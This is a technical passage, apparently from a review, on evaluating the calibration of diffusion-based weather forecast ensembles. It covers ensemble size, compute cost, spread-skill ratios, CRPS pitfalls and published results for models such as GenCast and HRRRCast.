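Suppose preparing for a heatwave costs a city 1 unit, a heatwave it hasn't prepared for costs 20, and heatwaves come on 4% of days. Never preparing costs 0.8 units a day on average and always preparing costs 1, so E_clim is 0.8. With perfect forecasts, the city would pay 0.04 a day on average. Now suppose it acts on an ensemble, prepares for three-quarters of the heatwaves, and prepares needlessly on 6% of days. It pays for preparation on 9% of days and takes the full loss on 1%, for an average of 0.09 + 0.20 = 0.29. The ensemble saves 0.51 units a day and perfect forecasts would save 0.76, so the relative economic value is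 0.51/0.76, or 0.67.

If the probabilities are calibrated, the city should prepare whenever the forecast probability is above 1/20, or 5%. Price and colleagues don't assume calibration, so they try every possible threshold for each user and report the best result, which estimates the value after ideal recalibration. A model whose probabilities are all half what they should be could therefore get a perfect score. The measure shows how well an ensemble separates dangerous days from safe ones, and the forecaster has to check calibration separately.

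### How many seeds are enough

ECMWF has run 50 perturbed members since December 1996 (Leutbecher, 2017, *Ensemble size*). Many studies of generative models copy that number, though it suits some purposes much better than others.

Ten independent members are enough to bring the RMSE of the ensemble mean within 5% of the best possible, as the first section showed. The CRPS levels off similarly. Leutbecher calculated in *How many ensemble members are desirable?* that going from 50 members to 100 improves it by about 1%, and dropping to 20 worsens it by about 3%. The (1 + 1/M) rule assumes a calibrated ensemble, but ECMWF's forecasts followed it reasonably well in tests with up to 200 members.

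Probabilities need more. If the model's true probability for an event is p, the share of M independent members that show the event has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/M).

| Model's probability | 10 seeds | 50 seeds | 1,000 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 14.5 points | 6.5 points | 1.4 points |
| 10% | 9.5 points | 4.2 points | 0.9 points |
| 1% | 3.1 points | 1.4 points | 0.3 points |

With 50 seeds, a forecast of 30% could easily have been 24% or 36% with different noise. For the 1% event, the standard error is larger than the probability. The chance that no member shows the event is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%, and the forecast will then be 0%. Otherwise, the forecast will be at least 2%, twice the true value. A user who should prepare at any probability above 1% therefore can't rely on 50 members to decide.

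If none of 50 members shows an event, the model's probability for that event is unlikely to be above about 6%, because an event with that probability would appear in at least one member 95% of the time. For any rare event, the relative error of the estimated probability is about 1/√(Mp), where Mp is the expected number of members that show the event. Estimating a 1% probability to within half its value therefore takes about 400 seeds, and estimating it to within a fifth takes about 2,500.

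Extreme quantiles are similar. Tempest, Craig and Brehmer (2023), in *Convergence of forecast distributions in a 100,000-member idealised convective-scale ensemble*, give the standard error of an estimated quantile as

√(p(1 − p)) / (√M f),

where p is the quantile's level and f is the forecast's probability density at that point. The density is low in the tails, so the error is large there. For a bell-curve forecast, a standard error of one-tenth of the spread takes 100 members for the mean, about 160 for the median, 450 for the 95th percentile and 1,400 for the 99th.

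Tempest and colleagues tested how ensemble size affects sampling uncertainty, using a one-dimensional model of clouds and rain simple enough to run 100,000 times. They drew repeated samples of different sizes from the results and measured how much each statistic varied. The uncertainty of the mean, the variance, the quantiles and other measures of shape eventually shrank in proportion to 1/√M, where M is the number of members, so halving it takes four times as many members. Statistics that depend on rare events followed this pattern only at larger sizes. With 50 members, the 1/√M formula isn't reliable for the 99th percentile, because on average only 0.5 members lie above it.

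A forecaster can use the 1/√M rule to decide how many seeds to run. Resampling the existing members estimates the current sampling error in, for example, the chance of a flood, and the rule then gives the number of seeds needed to reduce that error to an acceptable level. The calculation does not account for errors in the distribution the model has learned.

Model developers can often use much smaller ensembles. Leutbecher reports that changes in fair scores measured with 2 to 8 members predict the change in CRPS at ECMWF's operational size of 50. The members have to be exchangeable, which ordinary seeds are. A developer comparing two versions of a model usually gains more by using the remaining computer time for extra dates than for extra seeds, because only new dates add outcomes that help average out the luck in each day's weather.

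### What the seeds cost

GenCast uses 20 noise levels for each 12-hour step. Its solver runs the denoiser twice per level except at the last one, which makes 39 network evaluations per step and 1,170 for a 15-day forecast. One forecast takes about 8 minutes on a TPU v5, a Google chip for machine learning. Since the members don't depend on each other, 50 chips can produce a 50-member ensemble in about 8 minutes, while one chip would need about 6 hours and 40 minutes.

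On this scale, doubling the ensemble from 50 to 100 members takes another 400 chip-minutes and improves the CRPS by about 1%. A thousand members, which would make 1% events measurable, would take 133 chip-hours for each forecast date. A weather service could more easily run that many for one approaching hurricane than for every forecast of the year.

The largest reductions in computing time for weather forecasting so far have come from removing the repeated denoising. FGN makes each 6-hour step with a single pass through the network, which Alet and colleagues trained on the fair CRPS. A 15-day forecast takes just under a minute on one chip, about an eighth of GenCast's time, even though FGN is a larger model and takes twice as many steps. A thousand members would take under 17 chip-hours.

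Larsson, Oskarsson and colleagues (2025), in *CRPS-LAM*, did the same for a regional model of the Nordic area. They retrained an existing diffusion model's network design to make each 3-hour step in one pass, using 32 random numbers to create variation. A 57-hour forecast took about half a second per member on one graphics processor, about 39 times faster than the diffusion model. That ratio depends on how many solver steps the diffusion model uses. The errors were similar, but the faster model lost some of the finest detail that the diffusion model preserved.

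These models still generate members from random numbers, so the same calculations about the number of seeds apply. Each member takes a different amount of compute, though, which changes the case for stopping at 50.

Diffusion models can also use less computation by taking fewer denoising steps. Developers can shorten the sampler or use distillation, which trains a second network to reproduce many small steps in a few large ones. Both methods allow more seeds for the same amount of computation, but they can change the distribution of the resulting forecasts.

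The earlier bell-curve example shows the trade-off between sampler steps and ensemble size. Heun's method with 20 steps needs 39 denoiser calls and gave a spread of 1.03 times the correct value. With five steps it needs nine calls and gave 1.19 times the correct value. A forecaster could therefore run 50 members at 20 steps or about 217 at five steps with the same number of denoiser calls. For an upper-tail event with a true probability of 10%, the 20-step sampler's distribution gives 10.7%, and 50 seeds estimate that with a standard error of 4.4 percentage points. The five-step sampler's distribution gives 14.1%, and 217 seeds estimate that with a standard error of 2.4 points. The typical error, combining bias and sampling error, is 4.4 points for the 20-step ensemble and 4.7 for the five-step ensemble.

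On a single date the two are nearly equal. Over a year of forecasts, the sampling errors average out and the short sampler's bias remains. Developers can detect such bias with little compute by scoring a few seeds from each sampler on many dates, using the fair CRPS and a corrected spread-skill ratio.

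## How can a good score hide a badly calibrated ensemble?

A spread-skill ratio of 1 doesn't prove that an ensemble is calibrated. *Lost in Latent Space* (2025), a paper on diffusion models of physical systems, makes the same point. The ratio compares averages over all the forecasts in a test, so mistakes in opposite directions can cancel. Rank histograms and the CRPS can also miss serious errors.

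### Spread that doesn't follow the weather

Suppose the weather is settled on half of all days, and the error of the best temperature forecast on those days has a variance of 1 squared degree. On the other days the weather is unsettled, and the variance is 4. The table compares three large ensembles with the same correct mean.

| Ensemble | Variance, settled days | Variance, unsettled days | Spread-skill ratio | Average CRPS |
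|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 1 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.846 |
| Constant | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.00 | 0.871 |
| Reversed | 4 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.938 |

The squared error averages 2.5, and so does each ensemble's variance. All three ensembles therefore have a perfect ratio of 1, including the one that is most confident on the wrong days.

The constant ensemble's 90% interval contains the outcome on 99% of settled days and 81% of unsettled days, an average of almost exactly 90%. Every day it gives a 0.6% chance that the temperature will be more than 4 degrees above the mean forecast. The true chance is 2.3% on unsettled days and close to zero on settled ones. According to ECMWF, the main reason for making ensemble forecasts is to represent how uncertainty changes from one weather situation to another.

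The CRPS ranks the three correctly, but the constant ensemble scores only 3% worse than the calibrated one. A forecaster who has only the constant ensemble can't tell whether a score of 0.871 comes from the wrong spread or from weather that is slightly harder to predict. The rank histogram helps little, because the outcome falls in the middle fifth of the constant ensemble on 23.5% of days instead of 20%. Over 300 independent dates, that is about 70 days instead of 60, a difference that chance could easily produce.

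The usual remedy is to sort the forecasts by predicted variance, divide them into groups, and compare the average variance in each group with the squared error of the ensemble mean. The calibrated ensemble passes this check in both groups, but the reversed one fails because its forecasts with a variance of 1 have a squared error of 4.

The constant ensemble is harder to detect. All its forecasts belong in one group, and that group passes because its variance and squared error are both 2.5. With only ten members, the measured variance would differ between days by chance. A tenth of the forecasts would have a measured variance below 1.2 and a tenth above 4.1, but the errors would be equally large in both groups, showing the forecaster that the spread carries no information. A calibrated ten-member ensemble shows a milder version of this effect because its highest measured variances are partly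 due to chance. The test works better with 50 members because the chance variation in the measured variance falls from about 47% to 20%.

To find out which days the constant ensemble gets wrong, a forecaster has to group the cases by something else, such as season, region or pressure pattern. Leutbecher's *Diagnosis of Ensemble Forecasting Systems* describes a stricter definition of reliability, under which an ensemble must be reliable in any sufficiently large subsample of cases. The subsample must be chosen without using observations made after those used to start the forecast.

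Global averages can hide regional errors in the same way. *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (Asch, Rossellini and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the outcome fell inside the 90% intervals of three models at each point on the globe. GenCast's temperature intervals were more reliable over the ocean than over land, while NeuralGCM's were more reliable over land. Adjusting the intervals at each grid point until they contained the outcome about 90% of the time barely changed the CRPS, so the original miscalibration had little effect on the score.

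### A ratio below 1 without too little spread

Dirkson and Buehner show algebraically how errors cancel in the comparison of spread and skill. On average, the ensemble variance (corrected for ensemble size) minus the squared error of the ensemble mean equals

−(Δμ)² + Δσ² − 2ΔΣ.

Δμ is the difference between the long-run mean of the members and that of the real weather, and Δσ² is the difference between their variances from date to date. ΔΣ is the covariance between two members minus the covariance between a member and the real weather. Calibration requires all three to be zero, but the ratio is also 1 when nonzero differences cancel and make the whole expression zero.

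In one of their simulations, the members' temperatures had a variance of 4 across dates, compared with 1 for the real temperatures. The ensemble variance and the squared error were both about 0.7, and the rank histogram was flat. But when the ensemble mean was 3 degrees above normal, the real temperature averaged only 1.6 degrees above normal. When the mean was 3 degrees below normal, the real temperature averaged only 1.6 degrees below, so there was no overall bias. The error was much smaller than the spread on days when the ensemble mean was close to normal, which balanced the large errors on unusual days. The forecasts gave far too high a probability of temperatures in the top 5%.

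The same kind of fault can make an ensemble look under-dispersed when its spread is already too large. Dirkson and Buehner revisit an example in which the members vary twice as much from date to date as the real weather, although two members are correlated with each other as strongly as each is with the outcome (0.9). The ensemble variance is 0.4 and the squared error is 1.0, so the ratio of their square roots is 0.63 and the rank histogram is U-shaped. The correct response is to halve each member's departure from normal, although the obvious one is to add noise to each member.

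| Version | Ensemble variance | Squared error of the mean | Spread-skill ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.63 |
| With added noise | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| With departures halved | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.00 |

Both corrections give a ratio of 1 and a flat histogram. The first leaves the squared error unchanged and makes the members vary even more, while the second reduces the error by 90% and calibrates the ensemble. So HRRRCast's ratio of about 0.6 is not enough to show that the model needs more spread, although too little spread is still the more common explanation.

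Dirkson and Buehner found this problem in real forecasts from Canada's operational ensemble, which they examined for summer temperatures five days ahead, about 750 metres above sea level. Over the southeastern United States, spread matched error once they had allowed for average bias. But the forecasts varied too much from date to date, and even with the bias removed, they overestimated the chance of temperatures in the top 5%. Dirkson and Buehner recommend checking the mean, the date-to-date variance and the correlations separately at each location.

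### Bias

A constant bias of b adds b² to the mean squared error but doesn't change the spread. If the spread is correct at 1 degree and every forecast is 0.75 degrees too cold, the ratio of spread to error is 1/√(1 + 0.75²), or 0.80, so the ensemble looks under-dispersed. Widening the spread to 1.25 degrees brings the ratio to exactly 1, but the forecasts are still too cold and the spread is now too wide.

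A constant bias makes a rank histogram slope, but a bias that changes sign can make the histogram misleading. Hamill's *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts* (2001) warns that a U shape can come from a bias that depends on the situation, not only from too little spread. Suppose the forecasts are 0.75 degrees too cold in summer and 0.75 degrees too warm in winter, with the correct standard deviation of 1 degree. The outcome tends to fall near the top of the ensemble in summer and near the bottom in winter. Over the year, it falls outside the 90% interval on 19% of days instead of 10%.

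Subtracting the average bias for the year would not help here, because the biases in the two halves cancel. The forecaster has to estimate the bias separately for each place and season, preferably from earlier years so that the correction doesn't use the test outcomes. Leutbecher recommends removing bias before comparing spread with error, but notes that the bias can be hard to estimate and that the comparison is still useful when random errors are much larger than the bias. In the example, a bias of 0.2 degrees would lower the ratio only to 0.98.

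### What counts as the truth

Nobody knows the exact state of the atmosphere, so forecasters score their forecasts against either observations or an analysis, a best estimate of the state based on observations and earlier forecasts. Observations and analyses both contain errors.

As Price and colleagues note, scoring against a single analysis favours under-dispersed ensembles at short lead times. The problem is worst when the same system supplies both the starting state and the truth, because the two can share an error. Suppose today's analysis has an error variance of 0.5, and the same error persists in tomorrow's analysis. The forecast carries this error forward and adds an independent one, also with a variance of 0.5, so its total error relative to the real weather has a variance of 1. When the forecast is compared with tomorrow's analysis, the shared error cancels and the error variance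 is only 0.5.

An ensemble with the correct variance of 1 would then have a ratio of √(1/0.5), or 1.41, and would look over-dispersed. An overconfident ensemble with a variance of 0.5 would have a ratio of 1. The distortion shrinks as forecast errors grow. If the independent error has a variance of 10 a week later and the shared error is still 0.5, the correct ensemble has a ratio of 1.02.

Using a different analysis as the truth removes some of the shared error but counts any disagreement between the two analyses as forecast error. To avoid this, Price and colleagues score each model against its own kind of analysis, ERA5 for GenCast and ECMWF's operational analysis for its conventional ensemble. The choice matters most at short lead times. In *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026), the conventional ensemble's ratios of spread to error against ERA5 differed most from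 those against ECMWF's own analysis in the first days of the forecast. Against ERA5, its spread for near-surface temperature one day ahead was 1.97 times its error. For the other variables, its ratios were within a few percent of 1 from the third day.

Weather stations and radar are more independent of the model, but their observations also have errors. A thermometer measures one spot, while a forecast value represents an area many kilometres wide. If the observation error is independent of the forecast and has variance σₒ², it adds σₒ² to the measured squared error on average. With σₒ² = 0.5 and a forecast variance of 1, a calibrated ensemble has a spread-to-error ratio of √(1/1.5), or 0.82. At a longer lead time with a forecast variance of 10, the ratio is 0.98.

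Subtracting σₒ² from the squared error before taking the ratio corrects for observation error. For a rank histogram, the forecaster can add random noise with the same variance to each member before ranking the observation among them. Dirkson and Buehner note that the subtraction assumes unbiased observations whose errors are independent of the forecasts and the true state. This assumption holds less well for radar, which infers rainfall from reflected signals, so its errors tend to grow with rain intensity and to be correlated between neighbouring places. Overestimating the observation error can make an overconfident ensemble look calibrated.

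### Correct at every place and wrong for the region

The scores discussed so far evaluate one variable at one place and time. An ensemble that passes at every place is marginally calibrated, but joint calibration also requires the right relationships between places, times and variables. Alet and colleagues point out that a separate model for each location could achieve the best possible CRPS everywhere and still miss all the correlations between locations.

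Suppose temperatures in two neighbouring towns vary around the forecast with a standard deviation of 1 degree and a correlation of 0.8. Each town has its own model, whose members have the correct mean and spread but are independent of the other town's members. The ratio of forecast to true standard deviation is then 1 for each town. For the sum of the two temperatures, the forecast variance is 2 and the true variance is 3.6, so the ratio is 0.75 and the ensemble is too narrow. For the difference between them, the variances are 2 and 0.4, so the ratio is 2.24 and the ensemble is too wide.

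The table gives the expected scores, with lower values better throughout.

| Score | Correct joint forecast | Separate forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| CRPS in each town | 0.564 | 0.564 |
| CRPS of the two-town average | 0.535 | 0.545 |
| CRPS of the difference | 0.357 | 0.438 |
| Energy score | 0.843 | 0.868 |
| Variogram score | 0.077 | 0.182 |

Pooled CRPS scores the forecast of an average or maximum over an area. In this example it gets only 2% worse when the correlation is missing, but the effect grows with the number of places. For the total output of the 100 wind farms in the earlier example, forecasting each farm separately would give a CRPS 26% worse than a correct joint forecast.

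Scoring derived quantities tests the relationships between variables. Wind speed depends on both the eastward and northward wind, so Alet and colleagues calculated and scored it for each member. They did the same for the difference in geopotential (a measure of the height of a pressure level) between two levels of the atmosphere, which matters for tropical cyclones. Price and colleagues ran a test closer to practical use. They interpolated the forecast winds to 5,344 wind farm sites, converted them to power with a standard curve, and scored the total power of the farms within areas 120 to 480 km wide.

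The energy score extends the CRPS to many values at once:

ES = E‖X − y‖ − ½ E‖X − X′‖,

where the bars denote the straight-line distance between whole sets of values. The score is strictly proper, but it often responds weakly to correlations. In the example it is only 3% worse for the separate forecasts.

The variogram score compares differences between places directly. For each pair of places i and j, it is

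(|yᵢ − yⱼ|^p − E|Xᵢ − Xⱼ|^p)²,

added up over the pairs, usually with greater weight for nearby ones. The power p is often 0.5, as in the table, where the separate forecasts score 2.4 times as badly as the correct one. But the score doesn't change if every temperature is 5 degrees too high, so it is useful only alongside the CRPS or another score that detects such errors.

### Extreme events

After a disastrous storm, people ask which model predicted it. But if a test includes only days when an extreme event happened, a model can score well by always predicting one. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) takes its name from this problem.

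In their simulation, the outcome has a total variance of 1, one third of it predictable. The "perfect" forecaster knows the predictable part and forecasts the correct distribution. The "extremist" adds 2.5 to each of those forecasts. Over 10,000 cases, the perfect forecaster's mean squared error is 0.67 and the extremist's is 6.96. On the cases with the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist has the lower error, 1.61 compared with 2.12.

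High outcomes tend to happen when the unpredictable part of the weather is also high, so a test that selects those days tends to select days when even an unbiased forecast was too low. This selection also makes well-calibrated probability forecasts look badly calibrated. In this simulation, the perfect forecaster's 90% intervals contain 90% of all outcomes but only about 49% of the highest 5%.

Asch and colleagues found that all three models' intervals contained the outcome less often when it exceeded the 95th percentile for the place and date. Some of that drop would occur even in a calibrated ensemble, so we can't attribute all of it to overconfidence.

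A test restricted to actual heatwaves leaves out false alarms. Lerch and colleagues show that grouping cases by the forecast instead of the outcome avoids this problem. For example, a forecaster can take all the days when the ensemble gave at least a 20% chance of extreme heat, including the false alarms, and check how often extreme heat occurred.

To compare models, forecasters can use the threshold-weighted CRPS, which adds up the Brier scores only for thresholds above a chosen value t. Replacing every member and outcome below t with t and then calculating the ordinary CRPS gives the same result. In the earlier example, the members forecast 1, 2, 3 and 6 millimetres of rain and 4 millimetres fell. With t at 5 millimetres, the members become 5, 5, 5 and 6, and the outcome becomes 5. The score is 0.25 − 0.1875 = 0.0625, where lower is better. The one member with heavy rain raises the score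 because no heavy rain fell. The evaluation includes every day, so a model no longer benefits from predicting extremes all the time.

The Brier score for exceeding the threshold is also proper when it includes every day, but *Weighted verification tools to evaluate univariate and multivariate forecasts* (2022) notes that it tests only whether an event occurs, not how severe it is. The threshold-weighted continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) tests both. *Huge Ensembles Part I* (2024) uses it to compare a machine-learning ensemble with ECMWF's conventional one, and *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2025) uses it to compare an AI weather model with a high-resolution physics model.

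The threshold should come from past climate, not from the test outcomes. The test needs many years or many widely separated places, because a 1-in-100 threshold gives fewer than four events a year at one location, and the score can then depend heavily on one storm. Taillardat, Fougères and colleagues (2019), in *Extreme events evaluation using CRPS distributions*, argue that some properties of the CRPS cause problems when scores derived from it are used to judge extremes. They propose treating the scores as random variables and analysing them with extreme value theory, the statistics of rare, very large values.

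## How well calibrated are the weather ensembles measured so far?

Most diffusion weather ensembles measured so far are overconfident. When the members differ only in their noise, published spread-skill ratios range from about 0.4 to almost 1, depending on the model, the variable and the lead time. GenCast is better calibrated, with ratios usually close to 1, but its members differ in more than their noise.

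The table shows what these ratios mean for someone using the forecast. It assumes a large, normally distributed ensemble with the correct mean, so that its only fault is too little spread.

| Spread-skill ratio | Outcomes inside the 90% interval | Real frequency of high extremes that the ensemble gives a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 90% | 1% |
| 0.93 | 87% | 1.5% |
| 0.75 | 78% | 4% |
| 0.60 | 68% | 8% |
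| 0.43 | 52% | 16% |

A ratio of 0.93 would cause few users trouble. At a ratio of 0.6, events that the ensemble gives a 1 in 100 chance happen about 1 time in 12.

### HRRRCast

HRRRCast is the most direct test of running independent seeds. Abdi and colleagues trained it on a 6 km grid, using three years of analyses from the HRRR, the US government's high-resolution weather model. Every member starts from the same HRRR analysis and receives the same forecast from the GFS, the US global model, so only the starting noise differs. The ratio of spread to error averaged 0.6 over a selection of variables.

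The paper describes this spread as "adequate" in its main text but calls the ensemble under-dispersed in the appendix, which contains the measurement. The appendix is more reliable, but several details affect how far the exact figure can be trusted.

Abdi and colleagues evaluated ensembles of 3 to 10 members but don't state how many members the average is based on. They also don't mention a correction for ensemble size. If they left it out, the corrected ratio would be 0.69 for three members or 0.63 for ten. Part of their evaluation covers only 1 to 10 May 2024, a period with several major tornado outbreaks. If the ratio comes from those ten days, a longer test with fewer extreme days might give a higher ratio.

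HRRR analyses supply both the starting states and the truth used for scoring, which probably makes the ensemble look less overconfident than it is. It could look more overconfident against independent observations.

Some of the error comes from sources that the seeds can't represent. When Abdi and colleagues replaced the GFS forecasts that HRRRCast uses with GFS analyses, which wouldn't be available yet in real forecasting, HRRRCast's skill improved slightly between 6 and 18 hours ahead and more clearly after that. Part of its error therefore comes from errors in the GFS forecast, which all the members share.

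HRRRCast also predicts storms too rarely. It typically produced radar echoes above the test thresholds 0.4 to 0.8 times as often as they occurred. Widening the ensemble would not correct this bias.

### Global forecasts five and ten days ahead

Andrae and colleagues provide the best-controlled comparison. They trained several diffusion models on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015 and tested them on 2018, with ERA5 as the truth. Each ensemble had 50 members that shared their starting states and differed only in their noise. The models used the same small network design and the same deterministic sampler, Heun's method with 20 noise levels. They differed mainly in how they reached a distant lead time:

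- One model advances in 6-hour steps, each starting from the last. It copies GenCast's step-by-step approach with a smaller network and a shorter step.
- Another advances in 24-hour steps.
- A third jumps directly from today's weather to any lead time.
- The combined method takes 24-hour steps and uses direct jumps to fill in the hours between.

The table gives results for geopotential at 500 hPa, a standard measure of the large-scale weather pattern about 5.5 km up. Andrae and colleagues published the errors and ratios, and the spreads are calculated from those. Errors and spreads are in m²/s².

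| Method | Error, day 5 | Spread, day 5 | Ratio, day 5 | Error, day 10 | Spread, day 10 | Ratio, day 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6-hour steps | 602 | 447 | 0.75 | 812 | 707 | 0.88 |
| Direct jumps | 708 | 413 | 0.59 | 886 | 526 | 0.60 |
| Combined | 561 | 478 | 0.86 | 766 | 705 | 0.93 |
| 24-hour steps | 544 | 453 | 0.84 | 751 | 699 | 0.94 |

All four methods are under-dispersed, but for different reasons. On day 10, the 6-hour model and the combined method have almost the same spread. The 6-hour model has a lower ratio of spread to error because its error is 6% larger, probably from accumulating over 40 steps instead of 10. Its spread would be about right for a more accurate model.

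On day 10, direct jumps have a 16% larger error than the combined method and a 25% smaller spread. The weak link between today's weather and the weather ten days later could explain the larger error, but not the small spread. A calibrated model that had learned nothing about this link would produce the usual range of weather for the season, so its spread would be larger than the other methods'.

The ratio also varies between quantities from the same ensemble. On day 5, the combined method's ratio was 0.86 for geopotential, 0.90 for temperature both near the ground and 1.5 km up, 0.93 and 0.94 for the two components of the surface wind, and 0.96 for wind speed. By day 10 the range had narrowed to 0.93–0.99. Geopotential had the lowest ratio on day 5 for every diffusion model in the comparison. A single ratio for the whole ensemble can therefore overstate or understate how well calibrated it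 is for the quantity a user needs.

Random variation between training runs is unlikely to explain the differences between methods. Andrae and colleagues trained the combined model five times and evaluated each version with 10 members. Across the five versions, the ratio for geopotential on day 5 had a standard deviation of 0.015, compared with a gap of 0.27 between the combined method and direct jumps.

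They also tested Graph-EFM, which produces each step's forecast in one pass from a random hidden variable instead of denoising repeatedly. Its ratio for geopotential on day 5 was 1.13, about as far from 1 as the combined method's 0.86. But its CRPS was 24% worse because its forecasts were much less accurate, and the ratio doesn't measure accuracy.

### Storms and rain over the next few hours

*Kilometer-Scale Convection Allowing Model Emulation using Generative Diffusion Modeling* (Pathak, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) introduced StormCast, an NVIDIA model that also emulates the HRRR. It covers the central United States on a 3 km grid and advances one hour at a time. For each hour, an ordinary network predicts the mean, and a diffusion model then generates a random departure from it, using a second-order solver with 18 steps.

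Pathak and colleagues ran five members from each of 135 starting times between 8 May and 15 June 2024. The members shared the HRRR starting state and a single GFS forecast and differed only in their noise. They plotted the ratio of spread to error, corrected for ensemble size, and found the ensemble under-dispersed. They describe the analysis as preliminary.

StormCast's developers meant to train it on HRRR analyses but accidentally used one-hour HRRR forecasts. They then started most of StormCast's forecasts from analyses and scored them against analyses. Any systematic difference between the two kinds of data would add error that the seeds can't represent. Abdi and colleagues expect this difference to be small. They trained HRRRCast on analyses, and its ensemble is under-dispersed too, so the mistake is unlikely to be the main cause of StormCast's under-dispersion.

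The lowest ratio of the group comes from a model that forecasts rain up to 100 minutes ahead, described in *Physics-Guided Flow-Map Matching for Precipitation Nowcasting* (Nagashima, Bannai and colleagues, 2026). One network estimates how existing rain will move. A second network, guided by this estimate, turns noise into a detailed forecast. This second network is a flow map, which is closely related to a diffusion model but learns to make large jumps from noise towards data, and it needs only four steps.

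One evaluation ran 16 members on 8,096 storm sequences from SEVIR, a US archive of radar and satellite data. The spread grew with lead time in proportion to the error, staying at about 0.43 times the error. Correcting for ensemble size would raise this ratio only to 0.44. The rank histogram was U-shaped and heavier on the right, so the real rain often exceeded every member.

Individual members also predict too little heavy rain. The area where they predicted rain above the second-heaviest threshold was only 35% as large as the observed area, and at the heaviest threshold it was 20% as large. The ensemble's average probability of the heaviest rain is therefore about a fifth of its observed frequency.

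This ensemble's headline score nevertheless barely changes between sampling seeds. The score is the critical success index, which is the number of correctly forecast rain pixels (hits) divided by the total of hits, misses and false alarms, averaged over several rain thresholds. Nagashima and colleagues repeated the whole evaluation with three different sampling seeds, and the score of 0.361 had a standard deviation of only 0.00006.

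The stability of the score shows that the evaluation is repeatable, but it is not evidence of calibration, because an ensemble with no spread would give an even more stable score. Before scoring, the researchers combine the 16 members into one map, a probability-matched mean, which keeps the spatial pattern of the ensemble mean but replaces its values, rank by rank, with values from all the members. Combining the members removes much of the random variation, and averaging over thousands of storms removes most of the rest.

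The short sampler may contribute to the overconfidence. With one step instead of four, the combined forecast had a lower mean squared error (304.5 against 315.7) but detected less heavy rain. With eight steps, the error was higher than with four (325.0) and detection was slightly better. This fits the earlier bell-curve example, in which a sampler with too few steps returned forecasts close to the mean. But the researchers report the spread only for four steps, so we can't tell how much of the shortfall a longer sampler would remove.

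### Adding detail to a climate emulator

Guan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *High-Resolution Downscaling of a Lightweight Climate Emulator Using Diffusion-Based Super-Resolution*, use diffusion to refine the output of LUCIE, a fast climate emulator, from a grid spacing of about 300 km to about 28 km. They trained the downscaling models on ERA5 data from 2000 to 2009 and applied them to LUCIE's output for 2010 to 2018. They report that the resulting ensembles are not yet well calibrated, and that some bias remains even when the coarse input comes from ERA5 itself.

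Changing the seed in this system changes only the added detail. LUCIE is too warm near the ground over land and produces too little annual rain. Guan and colleagues deliberately don't correct these errors before downscaling, so the output from every seed shares them.

Calibration is also harder to test for a climate emulator than for a weather forecast. A free-running emulator diverges from the real sequence of weather within weeks, so its map for a date in 2015 shows only a possible day in that climate. Comparing that map with the real weather on that date would give a large error however good the downscaling was. The spread can be meaningfully tested date by date only when the coarse input describes the real weather.

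### GenCast

Price and colleagues ran 50 GenCast members on dates throughout 2019 and compared them with ERA5. The spread-skill ratio was above 1 in the first day or two, which is expected when scoring against a single analysis, and close to 1 from two or three days ahead onwards. The rank histograms were generally very flat after the first one to three days.

For comparison, the ratios for ECMWF's conventional ensemble were also mostly close to 1, but it was somewhat under-dispersed for temperature near the ground, temperature high in the atmosphere and humidity about 3 km up. GenCast's rank histograms were flatter than ECMWF's in most cases. They were also flatter for rainfall, which Price and colleagues left out of their main results because they doubt the quality of ERA5's rainfall data. All these results are global averages, so they don't show the regional errors described earlier.

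GenCast's team also built an ensemble from the deterministic GraphCast, using the perturbed starting states and extra random fields described earlier. This ensemble was still overconfident for almost every variable and lead time, with U-shaped rank histograms. Its CRPS was worse than GenCast's on 99.6% of the measures. The two models differ in network design as well as training, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that GenCast's learned noise supplies realistic spread that perturbed starting states alone did not.

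However, GenCast's members also start from different weather states, and its sampler adds fresh noise while generating each forecast, so its results do not isolate the effect of independent starting noise.

Price and colleagues' published settings allow a rough estimate of that fresh noise's effect. At each solver step where the noise level is above 0.75, the sampler raises the noise level by 12.5%, adding noise 5% stronger than the exact theory requires. After the 14 steps in this range, almost all the noise in the partly finished forecast comes from these additions. In the earlier bell-curve example, with a perfect denoiser and an exact solver, this makes the forecast distribution about 5% too wide at each 12-hour step.

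A real denoiser may have learned too narrow a distribution, in which case the extra width would offset some of the error. The estimate doesn't show how much the extra width contributed to GenCast's calibration, because the effect on a 15-day forecast also depends on how the differences grow from step to step.

### SEEDS

*Generative emulation of weather forecast ensembles with diffusion models* (Li, Carver and colleagues, 2024) describes SEEDS, a Google system that uses diffusion to enlarge a conventional ensemble. Its "seeds" are a few forecasts from a physics-based model, rather than random seeds. The diffusion model takes these forecasts as input and generates many more members from random noise.

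One version of SEEDS was trained to imitate the conventional ensemble, and its output had similar statistical properties and skill. Another was trained to also correct the conventional system's biases, and its probabilities were more reliable than the original ensemble's. The input forecasts give the network some information about how far physics-based forecasts disagree that day. A model that starts from one analysis lacks this information, so we can infer little from SEEDS about how well random seeds would work from a single starting state.

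### What the better results have in common

The table lists the designs side by side. Every ensemble in it except GenCast's varied only the noise.

| Model | Sampler | Members | Lead time | Truth | Ratio of spread to error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRRRCast | DDIM, 30 to 50 steps | 3 to 10 | Up to 48 hours | HRRR analysis | About 0.6 on average |
| StormCast | Second-order, 18 steps | 5 | Up to 12 hours | HRRR analysis, radar for storm echoes | Below 1 |
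| Nagashima and colleagues' rain model | Flow map, 4 steps | 16 | Up to 100 minutes | Radar | About 0.43 |
| Andrae and colleagues, direct jumps | Heun, 20 noise levels | 50 | 5 and 10 days | ERA5 | 0.59 and 0.60 |
| Andrae and colleagues, 6-hour steps | Heun, 20 noise levels | 50 | 5 and 10 days | ERA5 | 0.75 and 0.88 |
| Andrae and colleagues, combined | Heun, 20 noise levels | 50 | 5 and 10 days | ERA5 | 0.86 and 0.93 |
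| GenCast (starting states also varied) | Second-order with added noise, 20 noise levels | 50 | Up to 15 days | ERA5 | Close to 1 from day 2 or 3 |

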